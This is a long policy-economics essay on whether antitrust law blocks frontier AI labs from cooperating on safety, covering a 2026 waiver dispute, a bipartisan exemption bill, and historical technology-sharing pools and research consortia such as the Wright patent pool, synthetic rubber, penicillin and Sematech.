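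A company can also decline to join. In the sharing game, disclosure reduced a lab's payoff by 3 because the lab lost some of its advantage. An antitrust defence removes the additional legal risk but doesn't reduce that loss. A leading lab that expects to give more than it gets would therefore still stay out, unless the government also offered something like a contract or penalized refusal.

### The dispute over a waiver

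Amodei brought the issue to public attention in September 2026, when he called for AI development to slow down. He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been in safety talks with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

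Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, accusing them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The consumers want triple damages and an injunction. Their complaint relies on press reports and the executives' public statements, and contains no internal documents. They allege that Amodei made an offer and the others accepted it in public. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows he knew the plan was legally risky. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

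The plaintiffs may well fail to prove an agreement, since executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything. But the lawsuit weakens the case for relying on the government's goodwill. Someone other than the government sued after only about a week, and a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented the suit.

Antitrust officials past and present were mostly unsympathetic to the request. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said he was giving his personal opinion, objected to companies seeking regulation and an exemption together. He thought the regulation would protect the established labs by creating barriers to entry. At a later event he called the combination "moat-digging". Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines on cooperation, so he isn't opposed to all such guidance.

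Mondaq reports that Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, thought existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products and said they contained no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety and security work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, also thought existing law could accommodate safety cooperation, and he offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern.

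Smaller AI companies had a commercial reason to object. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, wrote that a small group of companies with aligned commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

The two sides were partly talking about different kinds of cooperation. Kanter and Lehane are probably right about threat warnings and joint tests, which labs can defend under existing law. Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement several critics cited doesn't settle whether labs may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Amodei had good reason to think that labs needed legal protection for an agreed slowdown, although the phrase "safety conversations" understated it. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad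 exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

### The Banks and Schiff bill

Congress already had a proposal that covered both. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) presented it on 23 July mainly as a defence against foreign companies that copy American models by distillation. Google was the only frontier lab listed as an endorser. The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), covers much more than distillation.

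The bill would let labs exchange information or "assistance" to deal with certain risks, including model theft by hostile states, AI help with weapons of mass destruction, the loss of human control over an AI system, and AI that dangerously improves itself. Assistance includes hardware, data and staff, so a lab could lend a competitor chips for a security test.

Labs could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI. They would first have to notify the head of the antitrust division in writing, describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they wouldn't need approval. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so a smaller company might not find out that the leading labs had agreed on a delay that affected it. This is a weakness, given Ferguson's and Gomez's concerns.

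The exemption is narrow. A lab would have to prove in court that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, with at most an insubstantial part of its action serving other ends. A slowdown could save each lab billions of dollars in computing costs, and plaintiffs would surely argue that these savings were part of the purpose. A lab that received information from a competitor would also need internal controls on its use.

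The bill also has a remedy for agreements like the one in the smog case. The Attorney General could seek an injunction against an agreement by showing that it was likely to increase the listed risks overall. If labs agreed to hold back a costly safeguard, the government could try to block the agreement on this ground even if the labs had sincerely meant to improve security. Private plaintiffs couldn't use the same ground to defeat the exemption.

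Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that companies would lose "the excuse for staying silent". If antitrust fears are holding labs back, cooperation should increase soon after the bill passes. If it doesn't, Congress will know that commercial incentives were the larger obstacle.

The Senate bill, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee. Its supporters also tried to pass an exemption through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Gold reported in September that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in that bill. But the defence bill moved slowly. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the House passed its version on 22 July, eight days after a Senate vote to begin debate had failed.

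The contents of the defence bill were still unsettled on 1 December, when Lau and colleagues wrote that lawmakers were trying to attach export controls on chips to the final text. If the exemption doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January, its supporters will have to start again. They would have a reasonable chance, because the sponsors come from both parties and include Trahan and Obernolte, who wrote the FRONTIER Act together.

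### An order instead of a waiver

Congress could avoid much of the antitrust problem by requiring labs to cooperate. Felstead argues that the problem would largely disappear if a statute obliged developers to stop when a model crossed a specified danger threshold, because obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy. The DPA similarly protects a company from liability for damages that result from complying with an order under the act. The plaintiffs in the slowdown lawsuit seem to recognise that legal compulsion matters, since they stress that no agency compelled the labs to act.

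Informal pressure gives a company no such protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling. They argued that federal officials had known about the programme and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because the companies hadn't used the formal approval procedure that Congress had set out.

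Most of the pressure on AI labs in 2026 was informal. The White House accord creates little antitrust risk as long as each signatory appoints its own auditor and monitors its own systems. But if officials asked the signatories to agree on a common release schedule, a lab that refused might face retaliation, as Anthropic did, and a lab that accepted might have to pay triple damages. Officials could avoid this by using section 708 where it fits, or by getting legal authority to order each lab separately to wait, which wouldn't require the labs to agree on anything with each other.

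## What happened when governments made rivals pool technology?

In 1917 the US government pushed competing aircraft makers into sharing their patents. During the Second World War it brought rival companies into joint programmes to make synthetic rubber and penicillin. Output rose quickly in all three industries, mostly because companies were using existing technology. There is much less evidence that a government can make competitors invent new things together.

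### The aircraft patent pool

Orville and Wilbur Wright learned to keep an aeroplane level by twisting its wings, and in 1906 they received a patent that claimed any system with a similar effect. *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988) describes the dispute that followed. Glenn Curtiss, another aircraft builder, used hinged wing flaps instead. The Wrights sued him in 1909, and Orville won in 1914. Curtiss then made a small change to his controls, which forced the Wright company to start a new case. By 1915 every aeroplane used flaps, and in 1916 Curtiss got his own patent.

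Wright-Martin, the successor to the Wrights' company, demanded $1,000 for each plane that other manufacturers built. Some paid, and others hesitated to take military contracts for fear of a lawsuit. In January 1917 the secretaries of war and the navy asked for a settlement. After the United States entered the war in April, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a government body, proposed a patent pool, in which the manufacturers would license their patents to one another on common terms. Wright-Martin held out for large royalties until Congress passed legislation to condemn the patents (take them and pay compensation).

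The government also had contracts to offer. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed to the pool in June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars. A president would find it harder to threaten an AI lab in the same way, because the Defense Production Act no longer lets the government requisition property, and would probably need a new law, as in 1917.

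Members of the pool opened all their present and future aircraft patents to each other, except those on engines and instruments. They paid $200 for every plane they built, of which Wright-Martin got $135, Curtiss $40 and the association that ran the pool $25. Payments to each of the two companies would stop at $2 million or when its patent expired. Wright-Martin settled for less than a seventh of what it had been demanding. A member could leave, but the patents it had contributed stayed in the pool.

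The agreement still allowed some reward for invention. A member could claim royalties on a new patent if, for example, the invention did something that no aircraft had done before. Three arbitrators decided these claims, and nobody could appeal to the courts. Members took 159 patents to arbitration between 1929 and 1935, and the arbitrators awarded money for 51 and refused it for 87. By 1933 the pool had paid out $4.36 million in royalties, $4 million of it to Wright and Curtiss, the two companies whose consent the government had needed in 1917.

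American manufacturers built 83 planes in 1916 and 11,950 in 1918, according to *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation*, a study of pools in 20 industries. The patent pool doesn't explain most of the increase, since wartime orders would have raised output anyway. The pool let American companies use each other's patents, but it couldn't supply a fighter design because none of them had one. Apart from some naval crews in Curtiss flying boats, American airmen went into combat in planes designed entirely in Europe, as the historian Tom Crouch notes in a review quoted by Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015).

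### Was there a deadlock to break?

Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that government officials invented the story of a patent deadlock. Oxford University Press' *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014) summarises their case. The Wright company never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing, even after it beat him in court. The government then used its power as the dominant buyer to push the Wright royalty down to 1 percent, although Congress then considered 5 percent fair for enemy-owned patents. Patenting declined after the pool formed, and aircraft sales grew little for a decade. Katznelson and Howells suggest that the pool may have depressed innovation, but the end of the war is an obvious alternative explanation for the weak sales.

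Barnett (2016), in *The Anti-Commons Revisited*, also concludes that patent lawsuits didn't discourage aircraft production, and Crouch finds little solid evidence that they did serious harm. Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015) defends the older account. Whichever side is right, Wright-Martin cut its price sharply once the government, its most important customer, threatened to take its patents. But if the lawsuits caused no real deadlock, the pool mainly saved the government and other manufacturers money and did less to get planes built.

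The association faced legal trouble at once. *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* recounts how critics accused it of violating the Sherman Act, and at least four major public investigations examined the pool by 1935. In 1972, when its members built most American planes, the government sued to dissolve it. The Department of Justice's complaint, *United States of America v. Manufacturers Aircraft Association, Inc* (1972), challenged a 1928 version of the agreement. Members had promised to share all their patents and not to acquire an outsider's invention on terms that excluded other members. A manufacturer that invented or bought something first therefore gained little over its competitors, and the government alleged that this had delayed research.

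The companies accepted a consent decree in 1975 that ended the agreement. One antitrust official had called the pool "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". Bittlingmayer doubts that reducing competition in research was the pool's only or even main effect. He argues that weakening patents needn't hold back progress where companies have other rewards for inventing.

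The government demanded the pool for a war, then sued its members 55 years later for belonging to it. AI labs would have good reason to ask for a fixed end date and written antitrust protection before joining a similar pool. A section 708 agreement under the Defense Production Act offers both.

### Synthetic rubber

Solo (1958) writes in *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for the US Senate, that rubber was America's most important and most vulnerable strategic import in 1939. The government had started only a small stockpile. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of the natural supply, according to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*.

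The government paid for and owned the synthetic rubber plants, while private companies ran them. Oil and rubber companies shared the patents and know-how needed to make a standard rubber called Buna-S. Joining was attractive because the government bore the cost of the factories, and a tyre company that stayed out would have had very little rubber.

The research programme began in early 1942 with the main rubber producers and 11 university groups. PSLC, an educational resource on polymers, reports that the first goal was four plants making 30,000 tons a year each. All four were running by the end of 1942 but produced less than planned. A year later, 15 plants were operating and supply was beginning to meet demand.

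During the war the researchers concentrated on small improvements to existing processes. This suited the emergency, because a slightly better process in 1943 was worth more than a much better rubber in 1950. But the joint research continued until 1956, and the main dispute is over its later record. In a history of the programme, Morris (2017) concludes that it ultimately failed and that vigorous competition best encourages innovation. Morris thinks such government programmes are far better at improving existing products than at creating new ones. Solo was also a severe critic.

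The companies' incentives had changed by then. In wartime they needed rubber from any plant that could make it. After the war they could expect to compete for customers once the government sold the plants, as it did in the 1950s. A company with a promising idea for a new rubber would presumably have preferred to develop it in its own laboratory. A joint AI safety programme could have the same problem if labs contributed routine work and kept their best ideas to themselves.

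### Penicillin

By 1941 doctors knew that penicillin could cure infections, but nobody could make enough of it. Two scientists from Britain, Howard Florey and Norman Heatley, went to the United States that summer to look for manufacturers. NDHI's *Medical Innovation* reports that several companies, including Merck, Squibb and Pfizer, agreed to pursue mass production just after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December. In 1943 the War Production Board, which managed American wartime industry, selected 21 companies for a large-scale programme and gave them top priority for construction materials.

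This priority was valuable because steel and equipment were scarce. The government could do something similar today by giving labs in a joint safety programme priority access to chips. Unlike an order to share, this would give labs a commercial reason to join.

The most important shared technology came from a federal laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Manufacturers had been growing penicillin mould on the surface of a liquid, in thousands of flasks and milk bottles. The laboratory developed a way to grow it throughout the liquid in large tanks, as MIT Technology Review explains, and found a much more productive strain on a cantaloupe from a local market. According to HistoryNet, manufacturers made as much penicillin in July 1943 as in the previous six months combined.

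The federal laboratory had no sales to lose, so it could give its methods to every company. But skill in running the tanks would help determine which company could make penicillin most cheaply after the war, so each had good reason to keep some of that knowledge to itself. A company that shared a mould strain also didn't have to explain everything it had learned about growing it.

This suggests that a government can avoid much of the conflict between rivals by doing the critical research itself. Labs would lose nothing if CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, developed a good test for dangerous capabilities and gave it to all of them. But the Peoria laboratory already had fermentation experts, whereas most people who can evaluate frontier models work for the AI labs. CAISI would have to hire or borrow some of them, and borrowed staff would still work for a lab with secrets to protect.

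### When the state opens patents to competitors

Economists have studied several cases where governments issued compulsory licences, which let companies use patents without the owners' consent. They usually compare the licensed fields with similar fields that had no such licences. If patenting rose by 50 percent in the first group and 25 percent in the second, they would attribute only the difference to the licences. This removes the effect of a general boom, but not of anything else that affected only the licensed fields.

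During the First World War, the US government seized German companies' patents and licensed them to American firms. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) analysed nearly 130,000 chemical inventions and found that the policy increased invention by Americans by 20 percent. The new patents came from people who could build on the German work, so licensing led to new inventions as well as copies of old products.

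Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that invention in Germany was 28 percent higher in fields where the Americans had licensed away German patents, which suggests that the licensing didn't stop the original owners from inventing. They think this may understate the benefit, because the licensed fields had worse prospects to begin with. Perhaps American competition made the German companies work harder. But governments rarely license an enemy's patents, and the owners might have reacted differently if they had expected it to happen again.

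The best-known American case from peacetime is the 1956 settlement with the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly. The government had accused Bell of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The settlement required Bell to license all its existing patents for free, including those unrelated to telephones. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared how much later innovation built on Bell's patents and on similar patents from other owners. They found a lasting increase for Bell's patents, but only outside telecommunications. An earlier version by Watzinger and colleagues (2017) put the overall increase at 17 percent and found that young and small companies accounted for most of it.

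In telecommunications, a newcomer with a free Bell patent still had to compete with Bell, which both made equipment and ran the network that needed it. That is probably why the licences achieved so little there. If the same pattern held in AI, compulsory sharing would help start-ups and companies in other fields more than it helped the leading labs' closest competitors. This might still be good for safety, because small developers often can't afford to design difficult tests themselves.

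Patents are public, which limits the comparison with AI. Before 1956, an engineer could read a Bell patent and needed only permission to use it. AI labs rely heavily on secrecy, so competitors lack both the information and permission to use it, and a government would have to extract the information from people who might prefer not to explain it clearly. Even with patents, permission may not be enough, as many American drug companies struggled after the First World War to make products that German firms had dominated.

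### When patent pools reduce invention

As part of the New Deal's recovery policy, American regulators in the 1930s tolerated many agreements among competitors that they would normally have challenged. In *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation*, Lampe and Moser (2016) studied pools in 20 industries during this period. They estimate that patenting fell by 14 percent for each additional patent in a pool. In an earlier version, they found a 16 percent decline after a pool formed, mainly where competitors had pooled substitutes (technologies that do the same job in different ways).

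Pooling competing designs weakens each company's reason to improve its own, because a better design no longer takes customers from a rival that can use it too. Pooling complementary designs, which a product needs all at once, doesn't remove much competition. For example, if a safe aeroplane needs one company's wings and another's controls, a pool lets both companies build it.

Less patenting doesn't necessarily mean less innovation. Written Description's *Lampe Moser on Patent Pools* (2012) raises this objection and notes that the patents inventors did file in pooled fields improved in quality, as measured by later citations. Companies in a pool may have less need to patent every minor improvement to protect themselves from lawsuits.

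Lampe and Moser (2009) partly answer the objection by measuring sewing machines' performance directly, in stitches per minute, as well as counting the patents inventors filed. They studied the first American patent pool, which sewing-machine makers formed in 1856 and dissolved in 1877. Innovation slowed soon after the pool began, both for members and for outsiders, and resumed only after it ended. Lampe and Moser (2013), in *Patent pools and innovation in substitute technologies*, found that innovation increased in a rival technology that was technically worse. The pool seems to have steered some inventors away from the best available design.

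The companies in these studies formed their pools by choice, and the government tolerated them in the 1930s. The results are therefore more useful as a warning about broad antitrust exemptions than about compelled sharing. But a government order to share substitute technologies could weaken competition in the same way.

AI safety tests for different dangers are mostly complements. If one lab has a good test for hacking ability and another has a good test for biological weapons, exchanging them would make both labs safer without much reducing their reasons to keep working. Two methods for detecting whether a model is deceiving its testers are closer to substitutes. If every lab adopted the same one and stopped improving its own, they might all miss the same deception. A government could reduce this danger by requiring labs to share their tests while funding at least two competing approaches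 to each difficult problem.

### Making rivals invent together

The studies of compulsory licences measure what happens when companies gain access to existing technology. Later inventors were free to work alone, and they kept the benefits of whatever they created. An order for joint research requires more, because a company must contribute its best people to work whose results its competitors will also own. The government also can't list future discoveries in the order, as it can list existing patents in a compulsory licence.

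The Liberty aircraft engine is a better example of rivals creating something together, and it came from outside the patent pool. NASA's *Model Research*, an official history, describes a meeting in June 1916 between engine makers and military officials. The chairman opened by saying, "There is not a good American motor made." The two sides argued that morning about who was to blame, but after lunch they agreed to set up a committee to work out a design and a way to produce it. According to the history, this cooperation produced the Liberty engine.

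The engine makers attended voluntarily. The government was the customer and gave them a clear specification. A navy captain told them that the services wanted an engine "no matter what it costs", and officials were willing to let companies make large profits. Most of the company representatives came from the automobile industry, which was already used to cooperating through its engineering society.

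Funding and willingness to cooperate don't guarantee a discovery. During the Second World War, chemists in Britain and the United States shared research on making penicillin synthetically, without mould. They found no practical method before the war ended, and the armies used penicillin made by an improved fermentation process. Funding both approaches was sensible because nobody could have been certain in 1942 which would work.

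Ownership also affects what companies invent. Hanlon (2019) studied a 1926 change in American law that gave manufacturers stronger rights over their designs for airframes, the body and wings of a plane. Innovation in airframes increased, but innovation in engines, where the law hadn't changed, slowed. A rule for AI could also affect related work. If labs could keep what they learned about capabilities but had to give away what they learned about safety, they would have a reason to move researchers from safety to capabilities.

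### What wartime had that AI lacks

Sharing technology in wartime cost companies much less because they had a guaranteed customer. When the government wants every plane or dose that an industry can produce, a company that helps its competitor doesn't lose many sales. In the sharing game, this would lower the cost of disclosure from 3 towards zero, so even a small reward would be enough to make sharing worthwhile. Frontier labs, however, sell mainly to businesses and consumers, who can choose a competitor's model instead. The government buys AI services, but no federal agency is known to have promised to buy shared safety research from all the labs.

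It could make such a promise fairly cheaply. If a set of tests cost $20 million to develop, as in the earlier example of a data-sharing law, ten sets would cost $200 million, the same as the value of the Pentagon contract that Anthropic put at risk. The money would cover the labs' costs but not the commercial lead they might lose, so the promise would work best for tests that reveal little about how a lab builds its models.

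American AI labs share an adversary in some parts of security. They all want to stop foreign governments from stealing their models, and a lab can help others by warning them about an attempted theft, with little harm to itself. But competition with China is also a common argument for developing AI faster. In 1942 the enemy gave rubber companies a reason to make synthetic rubber, the joint programme's product. An AI lab can believe just as strongly that it is helping its country by racing ahead and keeping its researchers on more powerful models.

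The wartime programmes also started with technology that worked. Planes were already flying, chemists could already make Buna-S, and penicillin had already cured patients, so the companies were trying to produce more of what already existed. Some AI safety work is similar. Labs can agree on what counts as a model breaking into a test network, and they can tell whether a new safeguard prevents it. But researchers don't yet know how to establish that a system much more capable than its testers is safe, or even exactly what evidence would settle the question. A government could set a delivery date for the hacking test, but it would have little basis for setting one for proving such a system safe.

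## What did peacetime research consortia achieve?

In peacetime, when companies have no guaranteed customer, governments have mostly paid them to do research together instead of ordering them to. They have usually done this through research consortia, in which competing firms jointly fund and carry out research. The best-known examples come from the chip industry. Japan's government backed a joint project in 1976, and the US government backed a consortium called Sematech in 1987. Companies joined for the money and because they feared a foreign competitor. Many found it worthwhile, but they mostly worked together on problems that weren't closely tied to the products they sold.

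### Japan's chip project

In 1975 a senior employee of NTT, Japan's telephone company, visited IBM and saw what he took to be a one-megabit chip. Japanese companies were just starting to make memory chips with a thousandth of that capacity. Shoji Tanaka, a University of Tokyo professor who campaigned for a joint effort, thought only a national project could close the gap, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project*.

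Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry led a project from 1976 to 1980 in which Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba worked on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), fitting far more circuits onto a chip. The project cost about 70 billion yen. The museum puts the subsidy at 29 billion yen, or about 41 percent. The National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations* puts it at 60 percent and adds that the companies had to repay the money if they made a profit from the technology. By either account, the companies bore much of the cost and risk.

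People disagreed from the start about whether competitors should share a laboratory, and the companies found it hard to trust one another. The joint laboratory brought together about 100 researchers from the five companies and a government institute, but most of the research took place in the companies' own laboratories. Yasuo Tarui, the joint laboratory's director, thought it succeeded partly because it stuck to "fundamental and common problems", according to the museum's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*. Its researchers studied crystals and ways of making very fine patterns on a chip, but not design techniques close to actual products.

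Even with these limits, the project struggled to attract the companies' best researchers. Observers quoted by the National Academies blamed its near-term goal of catching up with IBM. That seems plausible, since a company could expect to profit quickly from such work and so had good reason to keep its best engineers working on it in-house.

A review of Scott Callon's book *Divided Sun* in MIT Technology Review describes a project in which the ministry asked for more, requiring Fujitsu to give NEC and Hitachi detailed, proprietary information about an existing product. Fujitsu would not do it. The visiting engineers had to stay in their rooms unless they needed the bathroom, and they could not take the bus to the station in case they overheard Fujitsu's secrets. According to the review, the ministry's consortia worked when competition among the members wasn't a major problem anyway, and the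 VLSI project was arguably the only one in the book that even partly succeeded.

Trust did improve when researchers worked side by side. Tarui remembered that the VLSI researchers gradually became like old classmates. Nine companies joined a second project, which ran from 1981 to 1986 and studied circuits that combine light and electronics. Its goals were longer-term, and researchers from competing companies spoke more frankly than usual. The companies liked the project because the work was risky and they were not eager to do it alone.

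Japanese companies had a very strong position in memory chips by the early 1980s, and American officials and companies complained that the VLSI project had given them an unfair advantage. But the Japanese had already narrowed the gap with American companies considerably before the project began in 1976. The Japanese chip companies also didn't keep cooperating afterward. A speaker at a later National Academies meeting said there had been virtually no collaboration during the 1980s, before it revived in the 1990s.

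### Which consortia raised patenting?

In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara examined about 145 Japanese government-sponsored consortia that had usable data and began between 1980 and 1992, after the VLSI project had ended. They counted the patents that members took out in each consortium's field before, during and after the joint work, and compared them with those of similar companies that hadn't joined.

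Consortium members increased their patenting more than the other companies did, but the gain was only about 5 percent, measured by US patents, in the comparison that best controlled for differences between companies.

Some consortia did much better than others. They raised patenting more when members did research in similar fields, probably because each member could use what the others learned. They also did better when they focused on basic research. Consortia whose members sold competing products tended to do worse, though this result was less robust. Budget made little difference, which Branstetter and Sakakibara take as a sign that design matters more than funding. They acknowledge that their budget data were poor, so the result may partly reflect measurement error.

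They measured overlap in research and in products on scales from 0 to 1. In one of their estimates, an increase of 0.2 in research overlap went with about 14 percent more patenting, while the same increase in product overlap went with about 9 percent less. In their strictest test, the effect of product overlap was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Frontier labs overlap heavily in both research and products. The average Japanese consortium scored 0.47 for research overlap and only 0.17 for product overlap. If a consortium of AI labs scored 1 for both, the same estimate would predict about 6 percent less patenting than in the average consortium, because the harm from competition would slightly outweigh the benefit from similar research. This goes beyond the range of the data, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the Japanese government often chose companies that weren't direct rivals,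 so a government should probably expect worse results from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The study also found signs that companies held back their best ideas. The government usually assigned patents from joint research to the consortium, not to its members. Members patented more than other companies, but their lead shrank in roughly the fourth to eighth years, when many consortia were ending, and then grew substantially. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies delayed patenting useful discoveries until they could own the patents. The companies may instead have needed time to build on what they had learned.

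Companies also told the researchers that they often ran a parallel programme in-house when a consortium's technology looked commercially promising. AI labs in a joint programme could likewise keep a promising safety technique in-house, or hold it back until the programme ended.

### Sematech turns to its suppliers

By the mid-1980s American chipmakers were losing ground to Japanese competitors, and the Defense Department worried about relying on foreign chips. Fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed Sematech to improve their chip manufacturing. Congress let the Defense Department match their contributions with up to $100 million a year, and the department paid just under half of the roughly $200 million annual budget (Irwin and Klenow 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*).

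Each member owed 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $50 million in sales would have paid 2 percent, and one with $3 billion only 0.5 percent. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor complained that they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. About 220 of the 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, were on loan from members for six to 30 months.

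The members wanted better manufacturing but argued about how to get it. Flamm and Wang write in *SEMATECH Revisited* that the consortium's focus "zigged and zagged" in its first few years. Sematech initially bought equipment, experimented with it on its own production line, and passed what it learned to the members. To go much further, members would have had to reveal their own chipmaking processes, which were among the secrets that helped them compete. Their reluctance probably helped push the consortium towards work that required less disclosure.

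Sematech paid equipment makers to develop better machines. Its spending on these projects rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, when they took up more than half its budget. Better machines helped every member without requiring any of them to reveal its own process. But Sematech's support did not save the equipment maker GCA, which closed its factory in 1993 because too few customers wanted its products.

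LSI Logic and Micron left Sematech in 1992, and Harris left in 1993. All three complained that it had abandoned developing advanced manufacturing processes to give cash to equipment companies. So at least some members had wanted closer cooperation than they got. They may have expected to learn more from the others than they would have to reveal, but Irwin and Klenow don't report whether this was why.

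Sematech also had trouble reserving the benefits for companies that paid. At first, equipment makers had to wait a year before selling non-members machines developed with Sematech's help. Equipment makers and outsiders objected strongly, and Sematech suspended the rule in 1991. Members kept the right to buy new machines six to nine months before anyone else. That head start gave companies some reason to join but let the whole industry benefit fairly soon.

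Sematech's federal funding ended in fiscal 1996, by mutual agreement. The remaining members then paid more than they had when the government was matching their contributions. Flamm and Wang consider this the only certain evidence that a substantial share of the members found Sematech worth the cost. The consortium later admitted foreign companies, and by the early 2000s had eight American and five foreign members. It shut down as an independent body in 2015, after a long decline.

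AI labs could copy the arrangement with suppliers quite easily. They could jointly pay outside companies to develop testing software or secure computing environments, and a government could offer to match their payments. Each lab would use the results on its own models, without having to show a competitor how it trains them. This arrangement would probably meet less resistance than an order to disclose internal safety methods, but it would do little for problems that require inside knowledge of a lab's models.

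### Did members do less work, or less of the same work twice?

Irwin and Klenow estimated how Sematech affected its members' research spending, using data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 American companies, including six of the 14 members. Compared with non-members, these six cut their research spending by an amount equal to 1.0 to 1.8 percent of their sales. Using a figure of 1.4 percent, Irwin and Klenow put the reduction at about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending.

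Irwin and Klenow considered two explanations for why companies would form a consortium like Sematech. It might commit them to research that benefits everyone but that each would otherwise leave to the others, in which case members' research spending should have risen, though by no more than 1 percent of sales. Or it might let them share the cost of work that each was already doing, so that they could spend less and learn just as much. The fall in spending fits the second explanation better, and Irwin and Klenow regard it as a gain in efficiency. They also note that companies have every reason to save money this way without a subsidy.

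The $300 million drop counts members' payments to Sematech as research spending, so their in-house research must have fallen by more. If the six companies in the sample paid close to the maximum dues, their in-house research fell by nearly $400 million. Sematech's whole budget was about $200 million, so if the members were no worse off after the change, each dollar Sematech spent replaced almost two dollars of research inside these six companies.

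However, we can't tell from a fall in spending whether the members lost anything. Suppose each of the 14 members would have spent $10 million testing the same machine. If Sematech tests it once for $10 million and shares everything it learns, the industry saves $130 million without losing any knowledge. If Sematech spends the same amount but tests the machine less carefully than the companies would have, and they stop their own tests anyway, the industry still saves $130 million, but everyone knows less about the machine.

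Irwin and Klenow looked at productivity figures, but their estimates were too imprecise to help answer the question. They also asked all 14 current and former members. Of the five that answered, three said Sematech hadn't changed their total research spending, and two said it had made their research more efficient and let them spend less. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, for an investment of about $17 million a year. These answers favour the more optimistic reading, but they come from a few companies judging their own decisions.

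Flamm and Wang doubt both the estimate and its interpretation. Using Irwin and Klenow's data, they couldn't reproduce many of the published results, and one reported effect of about one percentage point shrank almost to zero. When they added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, Sematech still seemed to have reduced members' research spending somewhat, but the estimates were very uncertain. They also argue that economic theory is compatible with several explanations. The consortium would reduce useful research if members could leave the work to others, but members might do more research if it made some of their own projects cheaper to start.

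Japanese companies may have responded this way. *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that frequent participation raised companies' research spending and productivity. The parallel in-house programmes may partly explain this.

Chipmakers that repeat each other's experiments mostly waste money, but a lab that repeats another lab's safety test may find a mistake in it. Reducing duplication in AI safety research would therefore remove a useful check, even if it saved money. A government that subsidised joint safety research could also require each lab to maintain its own safety spending. It would have to watch for labs that met the requirement by relabelling other work as safety research, since the line between making a model safer and making it more useful is often unclear.

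### A consortium without a subsidy

American computer companies formed an earlier consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in 1982. They were responding to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer. William Norris, the head of Control Data, led the campaign for MCC, and Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, ran it. The Multinational Monitor (1984) reported that MCC planned to spend $50 million to $100 million a year on long-term research. MCC took no government money for many years.

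MCC recruited widely instead of relying on its member companies for staff, and the businessman Ross Perot offered the use of his private plane for two years to help the search. The wide search suggests that the members weren't supplying enough suitable people, though a new laboratory with ambitious goals might have looked elsewhere anyway. Hiring outsiders can improve the work, but it leaves a consortium with fewer people who know how to use the results inside a member company. Sematech's members found that its technology spread most easily through direct personal contact, and they valued having their own employees working there.

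Many of MCC's early members were mainframe makers under business pressure, so they may have had little use for research that would take years to become useful. MCC passed some technology to its members, and 14 new companies grew out of it, but its board voted in June 2000 to close it. Fear of Japanese competition had been enough to start the consortium, but that threat had faded by then, and MCC had no equivalent of Sematech's equipment programme to keep chipmakers interested.

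The subsidies for the VLSI project and Sematech were large enough to matter to their members. But the Defense Department's $100 million a year for Sematech was less than 5 percent of what six of its members spent on research in 1991. A government would have to offer much more to have the same influence on frontier labs, which spend billions. It might have more influence if it offered something labs can't easily buy, such as early access to classified information about attempts to steal their models.

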